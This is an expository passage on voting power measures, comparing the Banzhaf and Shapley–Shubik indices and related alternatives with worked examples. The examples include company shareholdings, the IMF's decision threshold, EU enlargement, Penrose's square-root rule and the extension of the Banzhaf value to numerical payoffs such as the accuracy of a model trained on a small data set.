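The case for the Shapley–Shubik index is strongest when voters can change the proposal, while the Banzhaf measure fits a proposal that comes from outside and that voters can only accept or reject. Napel points out that members often write the proposal themselves and gather support as they go, starting with the keenest supporters. The pivotal voter is then the least enthusiastic of those whose support is necessary, and the others have to make concessions to that voter. The order in which voters join therefore affects what gets passed.

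A similar argument works without any bargaining. Suppose the council of five is setting a budget, and each voter has a preferred figure and prefers budgets closer to it. The preferred figures rise in the order C, B, A, D, E. If A's figure is proposed, only C and B want a lower one, and they have 35 votes. Only D and E want a higher one, and they have 30. Neither group has enough votes to replace A's figure, so the council adopts it. If every order of preferences is equally likely, a voter's chance of holding the pivotal position is the Shapley–Shubik index. Here the index measures influence over the content of the decision, not a share of a prize.

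Felsenthal and Machover are sceptical of stories about the order in which voters join, and note that Shapley and Shubik themselves called the orderings "just a convenient conceptual device". Machover argues that nobody has a convincing model of bargaining among more than two players that leads to the index, and that the case for treating it as a measure of shares rests on the axioms of the Shapley value. The objection to the story of voters joining one by one is fair, but it does not apply to the budget example, which needs only an assumption about preferences. Napel advises using the Banzhaf measure for take-it-or-leave-it proposals from outside, and the Shapley–Shubik index when the members choose a point on a scale, such as left to right or low to high.

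### When the two indices rank voters alike

In a weighted voting game, the two indices always rank the voters in the same order. This follows from a comparison that the mathematician John Isbell introduced in 1956, in which voter i is at least as desirable as voter j if replacing j with i never turns a winning coalition into a losing one. Both indices give the more desirable voter at least as much power, so they can disagree only about two voters who are each the better replacement in some coalitions. This cannot happen in a weighted game, because a voter with more weight is always at least as desirable as one with less.

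The two indices can rank voters differently in games that are not weighted voting games, but small examples are rare. Napel cites one of Straffin's, with eight voters. A proposal needs the support of at least two of voters 1 to 4, and at least three votes from a second group, in which voter 5 has two votes and voters 6, 7 and 8 have one each. Out of 128 possible swings, voters 1 to 4 have 24 each and voters 6 to 8 have 22 each, so the Banzhaf measure ranks voters 1 to 4 higher. The Shapley–Shubik index ranks voters 6 to 8 higher, giving them about 0.105 each and voters 1 to 4 about 0.093. It gives more weight to swings that occur when five or six of the others vote yes, and voter 6 has six of those, compared with three for voter 1.

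### A few large voters and many small ones

Even when the two indices rank voters in the same order, their values can differ greatly. The gap is widest when one or a few voters have large weights and many others share the rest, as at a company's annual meeting. Game theorists call the limiting case, with infinitely many tiny voters, an oceanic game. Petróczy (2026), in *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system*, calculated both indices for a voter with 20 per cent of the votes, a threshold of 50 per cent, and a growing number of small voters with equal weights.

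| Small voters | Large voter's normalised Banzhaf index | Large voter's Shapley–Shubik index |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 47.67% | 25.49% |
| 100 | 74.40% | 24.75% |
| 200 | 97.74% | 24.88% |
| 300 | 99.89% | 24.92% |

Straffin's models explain the difference. The large voter is decisive whenever the small voters' yes votes come to between 30 and 50 per cent of the total. If 300 small voters toss coins, their yes votes will be close to 40 per cent, with a standard deviation of about 2.3 points, so the large voter decides almost every vote. A small voter hardly ever does, because the others' yes votes would have to be right at the threshold. If all the voters share one probability p, the small voters' yes votes come to about 80p per cent, so the large voter is decisive when p is between 3/8 and 5/8, a quarter of the range. In general, under simple majority, the limit for a single large voter with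 a share w of the votes is w/(1 − w).

Leech's *An Empirical Comparison of the Performance of Classical Power Indices* examines which index is more realistic, using the ownership of 444 large British companies in the mid-1980s. None had a majority shareholder, but students of corporate control have long held that 20 or 30 per cent of the shares can be enough to run a company if the rest are widely scattered. In Sun Life the largest holding was 22.2 per cent and the next was 3.5 per cent. In Liberty the two largest were almost equal, at 22.6 per cent each. The largest holder's Shapley–Shubik index was about 28 per cent in Sun Life and 25 per cent in Liberty, so the presence of a rival made little difference to it. The largest holder's normalised Banzhaf index was at least 98 per cent in Sun Life and about 20 per cent in Liberty, assuming that all the unrecorded holdings were as large as the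 data allowed. Among the 19 companies with a holding above 40 per cent, the Banzhaf index was over 0.95 in 18, while the Shapley–Shubik index was that high in only two or three.

Leech concluded that the Shapley–Shubik index was unsuitable for measuring shareholder power and that nothing in the results counted against the Banzhaf index. But nobody could observe shareholders' power directly, so Leech judged the indices against case studies, stock exchange rules and expert opinion about who controls a company. Leech also assumed that large shareholders could not take more than their fair share of the profits, which rules out the kind of prize that the Shapley–Shubik index is supposed to divide.

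The Banzhaf index has its own problem when there are many small voters, because a tiny transfer of votes can change it sharply. Weber (1979), in *Subjectivity in the Valuation of Games*, considers three large voters with 40, 30 and 20 votes, a quota of 55, and a large number of small voters who share the remaining 10. The small voters will usually cast about 5 yes votes between them, so the large voters need 50, and the second and third have exactly 50 together. As the number of small voters grows, the normalised index of each large voter falls towards zero, and the small voters have practically all the power. If a tiny fraction of a vote moves from the small voters to the first large voter, the second and third no longer have quite enough votes, and the large voters' indices jump to 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5. If the first large voter instead gives the same fraction to the small voters, the indices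 become 1/3 each. A large voter can thus gain from giving votes away. Weber calls a point where the indices jump in this way a pitfall.

The cause is mostly the normalisation. At the pitfall each small voter's Banzhaf measure is small, but there are so many small voters that their sum grows without limit and dominates the total. The first large voter's unnormalised measure changes much less, from 3/4 to 5/8 to 1/2 across the same three cases. Weber compares adding up the voters' probabilities to "adding apples and oranges", because each probability depends on a different view of how the other voters will behave. The Shapley–Shubik index does not jump here. At the pitfall it gives the large voters 3/8, 1/4 and 1/4 and the small ones 1/8 in total, and tiny transfers of votes barely change this. The jump is mainly an argument against the normalised form, though Weber took it as an argument against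 using the Banzhaf index at all.

### Four other indices

Several other indices make different assumptions about which coalitions will form. A minimal winning coalition is a winning coalition that loses if any member leaves. In the council of five, the minimal winning coalitions are AB, ACD, ACE, ADE and BCDE.

- **The Deegan–Packel index** (1978) assumes that only minimal winning coalitions form, that all of them are equally likely, and that the members of each split the prize equally. C is in two coalitions of three and one of four, so C's index is (1/3 + 1/3 + 1/4)/5 = 11/60.
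- **The Holler–Packel index**, or public good index, also uses only minimal winning coalitions, but each member gets the full benefit. A voter's score is the number of these coalitions the voter belongs to, rescaled so that the scores add up to 1.
- **The Johnston index** (1978) takes every winning coalition that some member could bring down alone, and divides one point equally among all such members. The points are then rescaled to add up to 1.
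- **The nucleolus**, which David Schmeidler introduced in 1969, is a way of dividing a prize of 1. It measures how far each coalition falls short of what it could win alone, and chooses the division that makes the largest shortfall as small as possible, then the next largest, and so on.

For the council of five they give these percentages:

| Voter | Votes | Normalised Banzhaf | Shapley–Shubik | Deegan–Packel | Holler–Packel | Johnston | Nucleolus |
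|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 35 | 44 | 45 | 30 | 26.7 | 58.3 | 37.5 |
| B | 20 | 20 | 20 | 15 | 13.3 | 18.8 | 25 |
| C, D, E (each) | 15 | 12 | 11.7 | 18.3 | 20 | 7.6 | 12.5 |

The Holler–Packel index gives B less power than C, although B has 20 votes and C has 15, because B is in only two minimal winning coalitions, AB and BCDE, while C is in three. The Deegan–Packel index also ranks B below C. This is arguably a fault, since B can do anything with 20 votes that it could do with 15. The extra votes are a disadvantage only if we assume that coalitions with more members than they need never form. On that assumption, ABC does not count, even though B is decisive in it, because A and B can win without C.

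Felsenthal and Machover consider this enough to disqualify both indices, but Napel suggests that when an index ranks voters in this way it may reveal something interesting about the game. Machover also criticizes the reasoning behind the Holler–Packel index. If winning brings a public good that can be shared without reducing anyone's benefit, the members of a coalition have no reason to exclude anyone, so it is unclear why only minimal coalitions should form. The Deegan–Packel reasoning is at least consistent on this point, since an unnecessary partner would reduce everyone's share.

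The geographer R. J. Johnston developed the Johnston index after Michael Laver criticized his use of the Banzhaf index to study the European Community. Laver argued that parties which could each destroy a coalition ought to share the profits. Johnston accepted this point but did not adopt the Shapley–Shubik index, which Laver preferred. According to Machover, Johnston's change turned "a good index of I-power into a bad index of P-power".

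The nucleolus arguably best describes how a prize gets divided. In the council of five, its shares are 3/8, 2/8, 1/8, 1/8 and 1/8, and each minimal winning coalition gets exactly 5/8. Maria Montero showed that it also follows from a model of bargaining in which a randomly chosen member proposes a division, the members vote, and a new proposer tries if the vote fails. For certain probabilities of being chosen, each member's expected share equals that member's probability, and these shares essentially coincide with the nucleolus. Napel recommends the nucleolus for committees that mainly divide money, and cites a study of the EU budget that supports this use.

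### Power without a decisive vote

The political theorist Arash Abizadeh objects to counting only swings. Abizadeh's *How Much Power Does a Voter Have?* describes a rule under which a proposal passes if party 1 and at least one of two other parties vote yes. If all three vote no, none has a swing, because none could have changed the result alone. Yet their votes caused the proposal to fail. Likewise, if two assassins shoot a victim at the same moment, both help cause the death, even though either shot alone would have been fatal.

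Abizadeh and Vetta (2024), in *A recursive measure of voting power that satisfies reasonable postulates*, give partial credit to voters who are on the winning side without being decisive. A voter scores 1 in any division where they are decisive and 0 in any division where they are on the losing side. In every other division, the voter's score is the average of their scores in all the divisions that can be reached by one winner switching sides without changing the result. The recursive measure is the voter's average score over all 2^n divisions of n voters.

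Take three voters, A, B and C, who all vote yes under majority rule. If B or C switches, the proposal still passes but A becomes decisive, so A scores 1. If A switches, A is on the losing side and scores 0. A's score for the unanimous vote is the average over the three switches, 2/3, which is the probability that A becomes decisive if one randomly chosen voter switches. A's recursive measure, the average score over all eight possible divisions, is also 2/3, compared with a Banzhaf measure of 1/2. If the rule instead requires unanimity, the recursive measure is 5/12 and the Banzhaf measure is 1/4.

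A voter's recursive measure always lies between their Banzhaf measure and their chance of being on the winning side. It therefore counts as power part of what Barry would have called luck. Whether that is an improvement depends on the question being asked. Napel describes indices such as Banzhaf's as measuring how sensitive the decision is to a voter's preferences and actions, and no single voter could have changed the decision in a 3–0 vote under majority rule. Measuring sensitivity suits someone designing a voting rule. Abizadeh's examples are about who caused a result, and there a method that assigns no cause to a unanimous vote looks wrong. Abizadeh also argues that the recursive measure explains why members of a permanent minority have less power than others even when their votes have the same formal weight. The recursive measure directly challenges Felsenthal and Machover's claim in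 2000 that every serious attempt to measure influence leads to the Banzhaf measure or a generalisation of it.

Abizadeh and Vetta (2022), in *The Blocker Postulates for Measures of Voting Power*, compared the measures on five requirements concerning blockers, voters who can veto any proposal. The Banzhaf measure fails four, the Shapley–Shubik index fails two, and the recursive measure meets all five. Two of the four set a minimum for a blocker's power. Under a unanimity rule with seven voters, each voter can block every proposal alone but has a Banzhaf measure of only 1/64. The result is weaker evidence than the scores suggest, since Abizadeh and Vetta both proposed the recursive measure and chose the requirements.

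The Banzhaf measure meets the requirement that adding a blocker to a body should leave its existing members' relative power unchanged. Suppose the council of five acquires a chair who has no votes but must approve every proposal. Nothing has changed between the five members, and although each one's Banzhaf measure is halved, A still has 2.2 times as much as B. Their Shapley–Shubik indices become 1/4, 1/10, 1/15, 1/15 and 1/15, so the ratio of A's index to B's rises from 2.25 to 2.5, while the ratio of B's to C's falls from about 1.7 to 1.5. Machover calls this a "flagrant violation" of the requirement.

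## Do real voting bodies behave as the index assumes?

The Banzhaf measure is the probability that a voter decides the outcome if every voter tosses a fair coin. This assumes that each voter is as likely to say yes as no and that votes are independent. Dropping independence may matter little in a small council. If the voters in the council of five all share one randomly drawn probability of saying yes, as in Straffin's second model, A is 2.25 times as powerful as B instead of 2.2 times. But in an electorate of a million, the same change cuts a voter's chance of deciding a majority vote from about 1 in 1,250 to 1 in a million. Penrose's square-root rule, the best-known practical advice to come out of the index, is about electorates of that size.

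### One vote among n

Suppose that n people decide by simple majority, and that n is odd so that there are no ties. A voter is decisive when the other n − 1 people split evenly. Write 2j for n − 1. The others can vote in 2^(2j) equally likely ways, and the number of these with exactly j yes votes is (2j)!/(j! × j!), so

chance of deciding = (2j)! / (j! × j! × 2^(2j))

Stirling's formula, m! ≈ √(2πm) × (m/e)^m, simplifies this. The large powers cancel and leave 1/√(πj). Since j is about n/2, the chance of deciding the vote is about √(2/(πn)), or 0.8/√n.

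The approximation is good even for small groups. With seven voters, the exact figure is 0.3125 and the formula gives 0.302. With 10,001 voters the chance is about 0.008, and with a million it is about 0.0008. Having a hundred times as many voters therefore cuts each voter's power only to about a tenth, because coin tosses rarely stray far from an even split. This makes a close result in a large electorate more likely than the number of possible results suggests.

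The same figure gives the expected margin of victory. By Penrose's identity, a voter's chance of being on the winning side exceeds the chance of being on the losing side by the Banzhaf measure. Adding this difference over all n voters gives the expected number of winners minus losers, so the average margin is about 0.8√n votes, or a share 0.8/√n of the total. In an electorate of a million that is 800 votes, or 0.08 per cent, so almost every large election would be a near tie if people voted by tossing coins.

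### From one level to two

Penrose was interested in councils whose members each cast the majority vote of a constituency. A citizen decides the council's vote if two things happen together: the citizen's vote decides the constituency's majority, and the representative's vote decides the council. The first depends only on people in the same constituency and the second only on people elsewhere. If everyone votes independently, the two probabilities multiply:

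citizen's power = √(2/(πn)) × the representative's Banzhaf measure

Under the square-root rule, all citizens have equal power if each representative's measure is proportional to √n, where n is the population of the constituency. Penrose concluded that a nation of 400 million should have ten times as many votes in a world assembly as a nation of 4 million. If votes are instead proportional to population, and there are many constituencies and none dominates, a representative's measure is roughly proportional to n, so a citizen's power grows with √n. This is why Banzhaf found that the Electoral College favoured voters in large states.

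Strictly, the rule is about the representatives' power, and weights proportional to √n need not produce power proportional to √n. *Square root voting system, optimal threshold and π* (2011) addresses this by combining square-root weights with a quota at which each EU member's power is close to its weight.

Multiplying a voter's power in the constituency by the representative's power in the council gives the voter's exact Banzhaf measure only if the constituency is balanced, meaning that however its voters split into two groups, exactly one group would win. Randolph, Goktas and Greenwald (2024) introduce this condition in *Banzhaf Power in Hierarchical Voting Games* and say nobody had documented it before. Simple majority rule with an odd number of voters is balanced, but a supermajority rule is not. In a balanced constituency, exactly half of all possible divisions produce a yes, so the representative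 is equally likely to vote yes or no, as the council's Banzhaf measure requires.

The product rule can overstate a citizen's power when some constituencies don't use majority voting. Suppose three constituencies, X, Y and Z, have three voters each, and a proposal needs the votes of two of the three representatives. With majority voting everywhere, a citizen's power is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. If Y and Z instead tell their representatives to vote yes only when their citizens are unanimous, each of these representatives votes yes with probability 1/8, and exactly one of them votes yes with probability 2 × 1/8 × 7/8 = 7/32. A voter in X then has a power of 1/2 × 7/32 = 7/64, less than half the 1/4 that the product rule gives.

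Randolph and colleagues require balance throughout the system, but their general formula needs it only in the other constituencies. The council can use a supermajority rule, so the product rule works for the Council of the EU if citizens within each country decide by simple majority.

They apply the rule to Slovenia's National Council, treating every step as a yes-or-no majority vote. Voters elect local councillors, who choose a member of the 40-seat National Council. In the town of Velenje, with 10,039 voters and 33 local councillors, the probabilities of casting the deciding vote at the three steps are 0.00796, 0.13995 and 0.12537, which multiply to 0.00014. In Ljubljana, with 65,041 voters and 45 councillors, the product is 0.000047. A Velenje voter therefore has about three times the power of a Ljubljana voter, mostly because the model gives each town's national councillor the same vote.

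### Are large elections closer?

The square-root rule depends on percentage margins shrinking as electorates grow. *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work* (Gelman, Katz and Bafumi, 2004) tested this using the presidential vote in every US state from 1960 to 2000. It fitted a curve in which the gap between the two parties' vote shares is proportional to n^α, where n is the number of voters. The best fit was α = −0.16. Coin tossing implies α = −0.5, and α = 0 would mean that the gap does not depend on the size of the electorate.

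In 2000 California had 38 times as many voters as Vermont. If every voter tossed a coin, California's typical percentage margin would be about a sixth of Vermont's. If margins were instead proportional to the number of voters raised to the power −0.16, it would be a little over half of Vermont's.

They repeated the analysis for both houses of US state legislatures (1984–90), the US House of Representatives (1896–1992), the US Senate (1988–96) and national elections in Europe (1950–98), leaving out contests in which the loser got under 10 per cent. In every case the exponent was closer to 0 than to −0.5. They estimated it at roughly −0.1 for all the data combined, which means the chance of casting a decisive vote falls as n^(−0.9), almost in inverse proportion to the number of voters, n.

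A separate estimate used forecasts based on information available two months before each presidential election. A voter's chance of deciding the election depended very little on the size of the voter's state. Voters in the very smallest states had a slightly higher chance, because every state has at least three electoral votes.

In the paper's most instructive test, a simulation, Gelman and colleagues took the presidential vote in each of the 435 congressional districts, removed the national swing, and grouped the districts at random into artificial "states" of the real sizes. The exponent for these states was −0.494, almost exactly the −0.5 of the square-root pattern. The voters were the same people, but the random grouping had broken the link between neighbouring districts. Real states depart from the pattern because their districts move together when, for example, a recession or a scandal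 pushes voters across a whole region or country the same way.

The square-root rule fails even when voters' opinions shift together only slightly. Suppose that support for a candidate varies from one election to the next around 50 per cent, with a standard deviation of five points, in states of every size. The chance that one vote decides the result in a state with n voters is then about 8/n. With 10,000 voters, that is a tenth of the chance if everyone voted by tossing a fair coin, and with a million it is a hundredth. A slight lean towards one side reduces the chance even more. If a million people vote independently, but each votes yes with a probability of 51 per cent, an even split is about 10^87 times less likely than with fair coins.

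Gelman and colleagues conclude that weights proportional to population are "basically fair", and that square-root weights would give voters in large constituencies too little power. Their data point to weights proportional to n^0.9. For Penrose's two nations, the ratio of weights would then be 63 to 1, compared with 10 to 1 under the square-root rule and 100 to 1 under proportionality. They don't recommend this rule because it "lacks the Platonic appeal" of the other two.

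Larger electorates do have closer contests on the whole. *Dislike of general opinion makes for tight elections* (2024) finds that countries with fewer than about a million voters tend to have large winning margins. But this is a break between two groups of countries, and Penrose's rule needs margins to decline steadily as electorates grow. The tests by Gelman and colleagues also cover only the lower level of the system, where citizens vote, and provide no direct evidence about how ministers vote in a council.

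Penrose also argued for the square root without using decisive votes. If 51 per cent of a constituency vote yes and 49 per cent vote no, its representative speaks for a net 2 per cent of the people there. Weights should be proportional to the expected size of this net support, which is about 0.8√n people if each of the constituency's n voters decides by tossing a coin. Weights chosen this way also make the council's vote track the popular vote as closely as possible, provided that the constituencies vote independently of one another. But if the percentage margin hardly depends on n, net support is nearly proportional to population, and so are the best weights.

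Later theoretical work also finds that the square-root rule depends on voters' independence. In *The fate of the square root law for correlated voting*, Kirsch and Langner (2012) use equations from the physics of magnets to model voters who influence one another, and calculate new optimal weights for this case. According to *Fair Representation and a Linear Shapley Rule* (2016), the square-root rule "lacks robustness". If the aim is to maximise citizens' total welfare, square-root weights are best when voters' preferences are independent, and proportional weights are best when everyone in a constituency wants the same thing.

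### Does a rule need realistic voters?

The main reply is that the index was never meant to describe voters. Felsenthal and Machover say that the purpose of measuring *a priori* power is "not descriptive but prescriptive". When the EU gave France and Italy equal weights, it could equalise only the part of their influence that comes from the voting rule. It could not make them equally influential overall, and did not try to. The index isolates the part that comes from the rule by treating every division of the votes as equally likely and ignoring everything else about the members.

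The economist Max Albert objected in 2003 that ignorance does not justify only one assumption about how people vote, since we could just as well treat every *number* of yes votes as equally likely. Felsenthal and Machover reply in *The voting power approach* (2003) that 20 voters can all vote yes in only one way but can split evenly in 184,756 ways. They think it irrational to give these two results the same probability when we know nothing about the voters or the issue.

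This is persuasive only if we already think of the voters as independent. If we suspect that proposals differ in their general appeal but don't know how, equal odds for every number of yes votes is a reasonable starting point, and it produces the Shapley–Shubik index. Leech defends equal odds for every combination of votes on the grounds that every voter has the right to choose freely. Gelman and colleagues object that treating all voters alike is different from treating all combinations of votes alike. In models where every voter has exactly the same position but votes are correlated, the chance of deciding the outcome can be proportional to 1/√n, to 1/n or to anything in between.

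Gelman and colleagues accept *a priori* rules in principle. Nobody proposes giving Utah and Massachusetts extra electoral votes to make up for being safe for one party. But they argue that an *a priori* rule should still be right on average, and that a constitution should not rely on a pattern that none of their data sets show. This objection seems hard to answer for the square-root rule, because the rule compares the power of people in electorates of different sizes, and the coin-toss assumption is wrong about how power falls with size.

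Felsenthal and Machover also use the index for prediction. They suggest that it is the best available long-run estimate of actual power, since nobody knows what a council will be voting on in twenty years. They cite their own forecast that the Council would "tend to get bogged down in immobilism" under the Treaty of Nice's voting rule for an EU of 27, because so few of the possible divisions would pass a proposal. Both uses need the index's assumption to be roughly true. If governments tend to agree, proposals can pass far more often than the share of winning coalitions suggests.

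Some conclusions hold even when votes are correlated. A null player can never change the outcome, so Luxembourg was powerless from 1958 to 1972 whatever we assume about how the six governments voted. In a weighted voting game, the ranking of the members also holds as long as the correlation treats them all alike, because a member with more weight has at least as many swings with coalitions of every size. The exact ratios of power do not hold, and neither does the ranking if particular members vote together. For example, Glen Cove in Nassau County lost all its power once Hempstead's two supervisors voted as a bloc.

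Correlation also makes it harder to say what influence means. Grimmett (2018), in *On influence and compromise in two-tier voting systems*, distinguishes absolute influence, the chance that changing one vote changes the result, from conditional influence, the difference between the chance of a yes result when the voter votes yes and when the voter votes no. The two are equal when voters are independent. But suppose Luxembourg had always copied France in the 1960s while every other member voted by coin toss. Luxembourg's absolute influence would still have been 0, but its conditional influence would have been 5/16, the same as France's. Conditional influence reflects agreement as well as power, so it cannot replace the Banzhaf measure for finding out what a member's vote can do.

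The index is also a useful benchmark for estimates of power that include alliances and preferences. The difference between the two shows how much they add to or take from the power that the voting rule provides.

### The IMF's decision threshold

The Board of Governors of the International Monetary Fund has 191 members, whose votes depend mainly on their financial contributions. Most decisions need 50 per cent of the votes, and some important ones need 85 per cent. Because the weights are hard to renegotiate, Petróczy looked for the threshold that would bring members' power closest to their weights, in a study first posted in 2025 that covers every threshold from 50 to 87 per cent. Measured by the normalised Banzhaf index, the best match is at 58 or 59 per cent, depending on how one measures the distance between power and weight.

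| | United States | Japan | China | Germany | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of votes | 16.49% | 6.14% | 6.08% | 5.31% | 2.63% |
| Index at a threshold of 50% | 23.26% | 5.54% | 5.49% | 4.84% | 2.43% |
| Index at a threshold of 85% | 2.90% | 2.90% | 2.90% | 2.90% | 2.73% |

At a threshold of 58 per cent, the United States has an index of 16.93 per cent, close to its share of the votes, and no member's power differs from its weight by a factor of more than 1.03.

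The effect follows from the coin-toss assumption. The other 190 members hold 83.5 per cent of the votes, so their yes votes average 41.8 per cent of the total. With a threshold of 50 per cent, the United States is decisive when those yes votes total between 33.5 and 50 per cent. The average is in the middle of that range, and a normal approximation suggests that the United States would decide about three votes in four. Raising the threshold to 58 per cent moves the range up, leaving the average at its lower edge, and the United States would decide about half.

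Petróczy takes a formula for the best threshold from Ruff: ½ × (1 + √(sum of the squared weights)), where the weights add up to 1. For the IMF this gives 60.91 per cent. If members vote by coin toss, the threshold is exactly one standard deviation above the average yes vote. The bell curve is almost straight there, so a member's chance of being decisive is nearly proportional to its weight.

A higher threshold also makes decisions harder to reach. At 58 per cent, only 26 per cent of all coalitions win, compared with about half under a bare majority.

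Petróczy uses only the Banzhaf index, on the grounds that the Shapley–Shubik index understates the largest member's power in bodies with a few large voters and many small ones. By a rough calculation, the case for raising the threshold mostly disappears under the Shapley–Shubik index. Suppose that all members share one probability p of voting yes, and treat the other 190 as a mass of tiny voters. The United States is then decisive when 83.5p is between the threshold minus 16.5 and the threshold. This range of p has length 16.5/83.5, or nearly 0.20, for every threshold from 16.5 to 83.5 per cent, so the United States has a Shapley–Shubik index of about 20 per cent at thresholds of both 50 and 58. A full calculation would have to allow for members such as Japan and China, which are not tiny.

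The 85 per cent threshold is a harder test for the coin-toss assumption. If governors tossed coins, fewer than one proposal in 10,000 would reach it. When one did, almost all the large members would be voting yes, and almost all of them would be needed. The United States therefore has the same normalised index as Germany to two decimal places, even though only the United States can block a proposal alone. But the Board does pass proposals that need 85 per cent, including the revision of members' quotas in December 2023. The same rough calculation puts the US Shapley–Shubik index at 18 per cent under this threshold. Coleman's power to prevent action is 1 for the United States, which describes its position more plainly than either index.

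### Enlarging the European Union

There is another difference between the indices in the Council of the EU. In another 2025 study, Kovács and colleagues calculated both indices for the present union and for enlarged unions of 33 and 36 members. To allow for alliances, they also calculated power when certain groups always vote together as a single voter. The table gives each group's share of power in per cent.

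| Group voting as one | Banzhaf, EU27 | EU33 | EU36 | Shapley–Shubik, EU27 | EU33 | EU36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France and Germany | 18.35 | 13.98 | 14.59 | 41.09 | 37.00 | 33.28 |
| France, Germany and Poland | 21.74 | 15.94 | 16.69 | 49.60 | 46.68 | 47.42 |
| Six founding members | 37.99 | 24.76 | 25.84 | 58.64 | 53.35 | 53.65 |
| Visegrád group | 14.93 | 12.49 | 11.53 | 14.36 | 13.13 | 12.10 |
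| Nordic and Baltic group | 14.95 | 13.85 | 11.79 | 10.72 | 10.05 | 8.22 |

Every group loses from both enlargements on both indices. France and Germany as a pair do better in a union of 36 than in one of 33 on the Banzhaf index, but worse on the Shapley–Shubik index.

The reason is that a proposal in the Council needs the votes of 55 per cent of the states, and those states must hold 65 per cent of the EU's population. If all governments share one probability p of voting yes, a proposal reaches 55 per cent of the states at a lower p than it reaches 65 per cent of the population. The population condition then usually decides whether the proposal passes, so the Shapley–Shubik index follows population fairly closely. Germany has 18.8 per cent of the EU's people and a Shapley–Shubik index of 18.1 per cent, but a normalised Banzhaf index of only 12.2 per cent. As the union grows, France and Germany's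 combined share of the population falls from 34 per cent to 32.7 and then 29.7 per cent, and their Shapley–Shubik index falls with it.

If states vote by coin toss, the number of states matters much more. Because of rounding, a proposal needs 15 states out of 27 (55.6 per cent), 19 out of 33 (57.6 per cent) and 20 out of 36 (55.6 per cent). The union of 33 is therefore the hardest of the three for a pair that counts as only two states. Adding three more members lowers the required share and restores some of the lost power.

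The number of states also changes the rankings. The Nordic and Baltic group has six states and about 6 per cent of the population. If it votes as one, the Banzhaf index ranks it as the most powerful voter in the Council, while the Shapley–Shubik index ranks it fourth, behind Germany, France and Italy. The Visegrád group of Poland, Hungary, Slovakia and the Czech Republic ranks first on the Banzhaf index and second, after Germany, on the Shapley–Shubik index. Such reversals are possible because the Council's rule is not a weighted voting game.

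If France and Germany formed a bloc, their combined normalised Banzhaf index would fall from 22.3 to 18.35 per cent, while their combined Shapley–Shubik index would rise from 31.7 to 41.09 per cent. As in the dispute over the Mediterranean governments, the fall in the Banzhaf figure does not mean that the bloc would have less influence on what passes, because the figure is a share of a total that also changes.

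Some findings are the same on both indices. Germany has the most power in the present union and would lose the most if all nine candidates joined. Ukraine would be the fifth most powerful member of a union of 36, with 5.4 per cent on the Banzhaf index and 6.8 per cent on the Shapley–Shubik index.

The Council's known habits do not fit coin tossing. Axel Moberg, a practitioner whom Felsenthal and Machover quote, describes a "strong consensus culture" in which negotiations continue until nearly everyone agrees. If 27 governments tossed coins, 24 or more would vote yes about once in 40,000 votes. The Shapley–Shubik index fits such lopsided results better because it assumes a shared probability of voting yes, but that assumption does not describe the bargaining that produces them. Felsenthal and Machover reply that ministers negotiate with the formal rule in mind, as if in a series of informal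 straw polls, so the power it gives each of them matters long before the final vote.

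## How is the index extended from votes to any numerical payoff?

The extension keeps the formula for the Banzhaf measure and lets v(S) be any real number instead of only 0 or 1. The number could be the profit that a group of firms would make together, or the accuracy of a model trained on a set of examples. For any such characteristic function,

Banzhaf value of i = (1 / 2^(n−1)) × the sum of [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)] over all coalitions S without i

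Player i's value is the average change in the payoff when i joins a coalition of the other players, with every such coalition counting equally. Haimanko (2017), in *The Banzhaf Value and General Semivalues for Differentiable Mixed Games*, describes it as i's expected marginal contribution to a random coalition that each other player joins independently with probability 1/2. In a simple game, this value is the Banzhaf measure.

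In *Decomposition of the space of TU-games, Strong Transfer Invariance*, Béal, Rémila and Solal (2014) credit the extension to Owen's *Multilinear extensions and the banzhaf value* (1975) and Dubey and Shapley's *Mathematical Properties of the Banzhaf Power Index* (1979). Haimanko credits the definition to Owen, who worked from Dubey and Shapley's account of Penrose, Banzhaf and Coleman.

Each player's value has the same units as v, such as dollars, and doubling every payoff doubles every value. Adding the same amount to every v(S) leaves the values unchanged, because the amount cancels out of each difference.

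### When joining can do harm

In a simple game the average is a probability, because every marginal contribution is 0 or 1. With other payoffs it is an expected change rather than a probability. It can be greater than 1, and it is negative if the player lowers the payoff on average.

Marginal contributions can be negative even when v takes only the values 0 and 1. *Cohesion-Sensitive Power Indices* (2026) explains that a marginal contribution in such a game is −1, 0 or 1, and that monotonicity, the condition that adding members never turns a win into a loss, rules out −1.

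The parity game shows what can happen without monotonicity. Its payoff is 1 if the coalition has an odd number of members and 0 if it has an even number. A stairwell lamp with three switches works this way. The lamp is off when all the switches are down, and flipping any switch changes whether it is on. The players are the switches, and the coalition is the set of switches that are up. The first switch raises the payoff by 1 when it joins the empty coalition or both other switches, and lowers it by 1 when it joins either one alone. These four changes sum to 0, so its Banzhaf value is 0. By symmetry, the other two switches also have a value of 0.

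The same happens with any number of players from two upwards, because exactly half of the coalitions of the other players have an even number of members. Each player always changes the result but has a Banzhaf value of 0. The Shapley value is different when the number of players is odd. With three switches it is 1/3 for each player, since a player is equally likely to come first, second or third and contributes +1, −1 and +1 in those positions.

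In a monotone game, a player with a Banzhaf value of 0 is a null player, because an average of numbers that are never negative is 0 only if all of them are 0. In other games, a value of 0 may mean either that the player does nothing or that large gains and losses cancel out. Michael Ben-Or and Nathan Linial introduced a measure without this cancellation for functions with two possible outputs. *Influence and interaction indexes for pseudo-Boolean functions* (Marichal and Mathonet, 2012) gives its general form, which for a single player is the average size of the change, ignoring its sign. By this definition, each switch has an influence of 1. The unsigned measure is useful for finding out whether a player matters, and the signed one for deciding whether to include the player.

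Normalising also fails when the values add up to 0, as they do in the parity game, because it would mean dividing by 0. A negative total is arguably worse, because the division works but gives misleading shares. For example, if three players have values of −0.03, −0.02 and 0.01, the total is −0.04 and their shares are 75, 50 and −25 per cent. The two harmful players get positive shares, and the only useful one gets a negative share.

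### A data set with three points

In an invented example from machine learning, the players are training examples and the characteristic function, called the utility function U, is the accuracy of the trained model. A programmer uses three labelled photographs to train a model to tell cats from dogs. Photographs a and b are nearly identical, and c has the wrong label. Without training data, the model guesses and is right half the time.

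| Training set | none | a | b | c | a, b | a, c | b, c | a, b, c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U (accuracy) | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.70 |

Many game theorists require v(∅) to be 0, but the formula does not need this, because the 0.50 cancels out.

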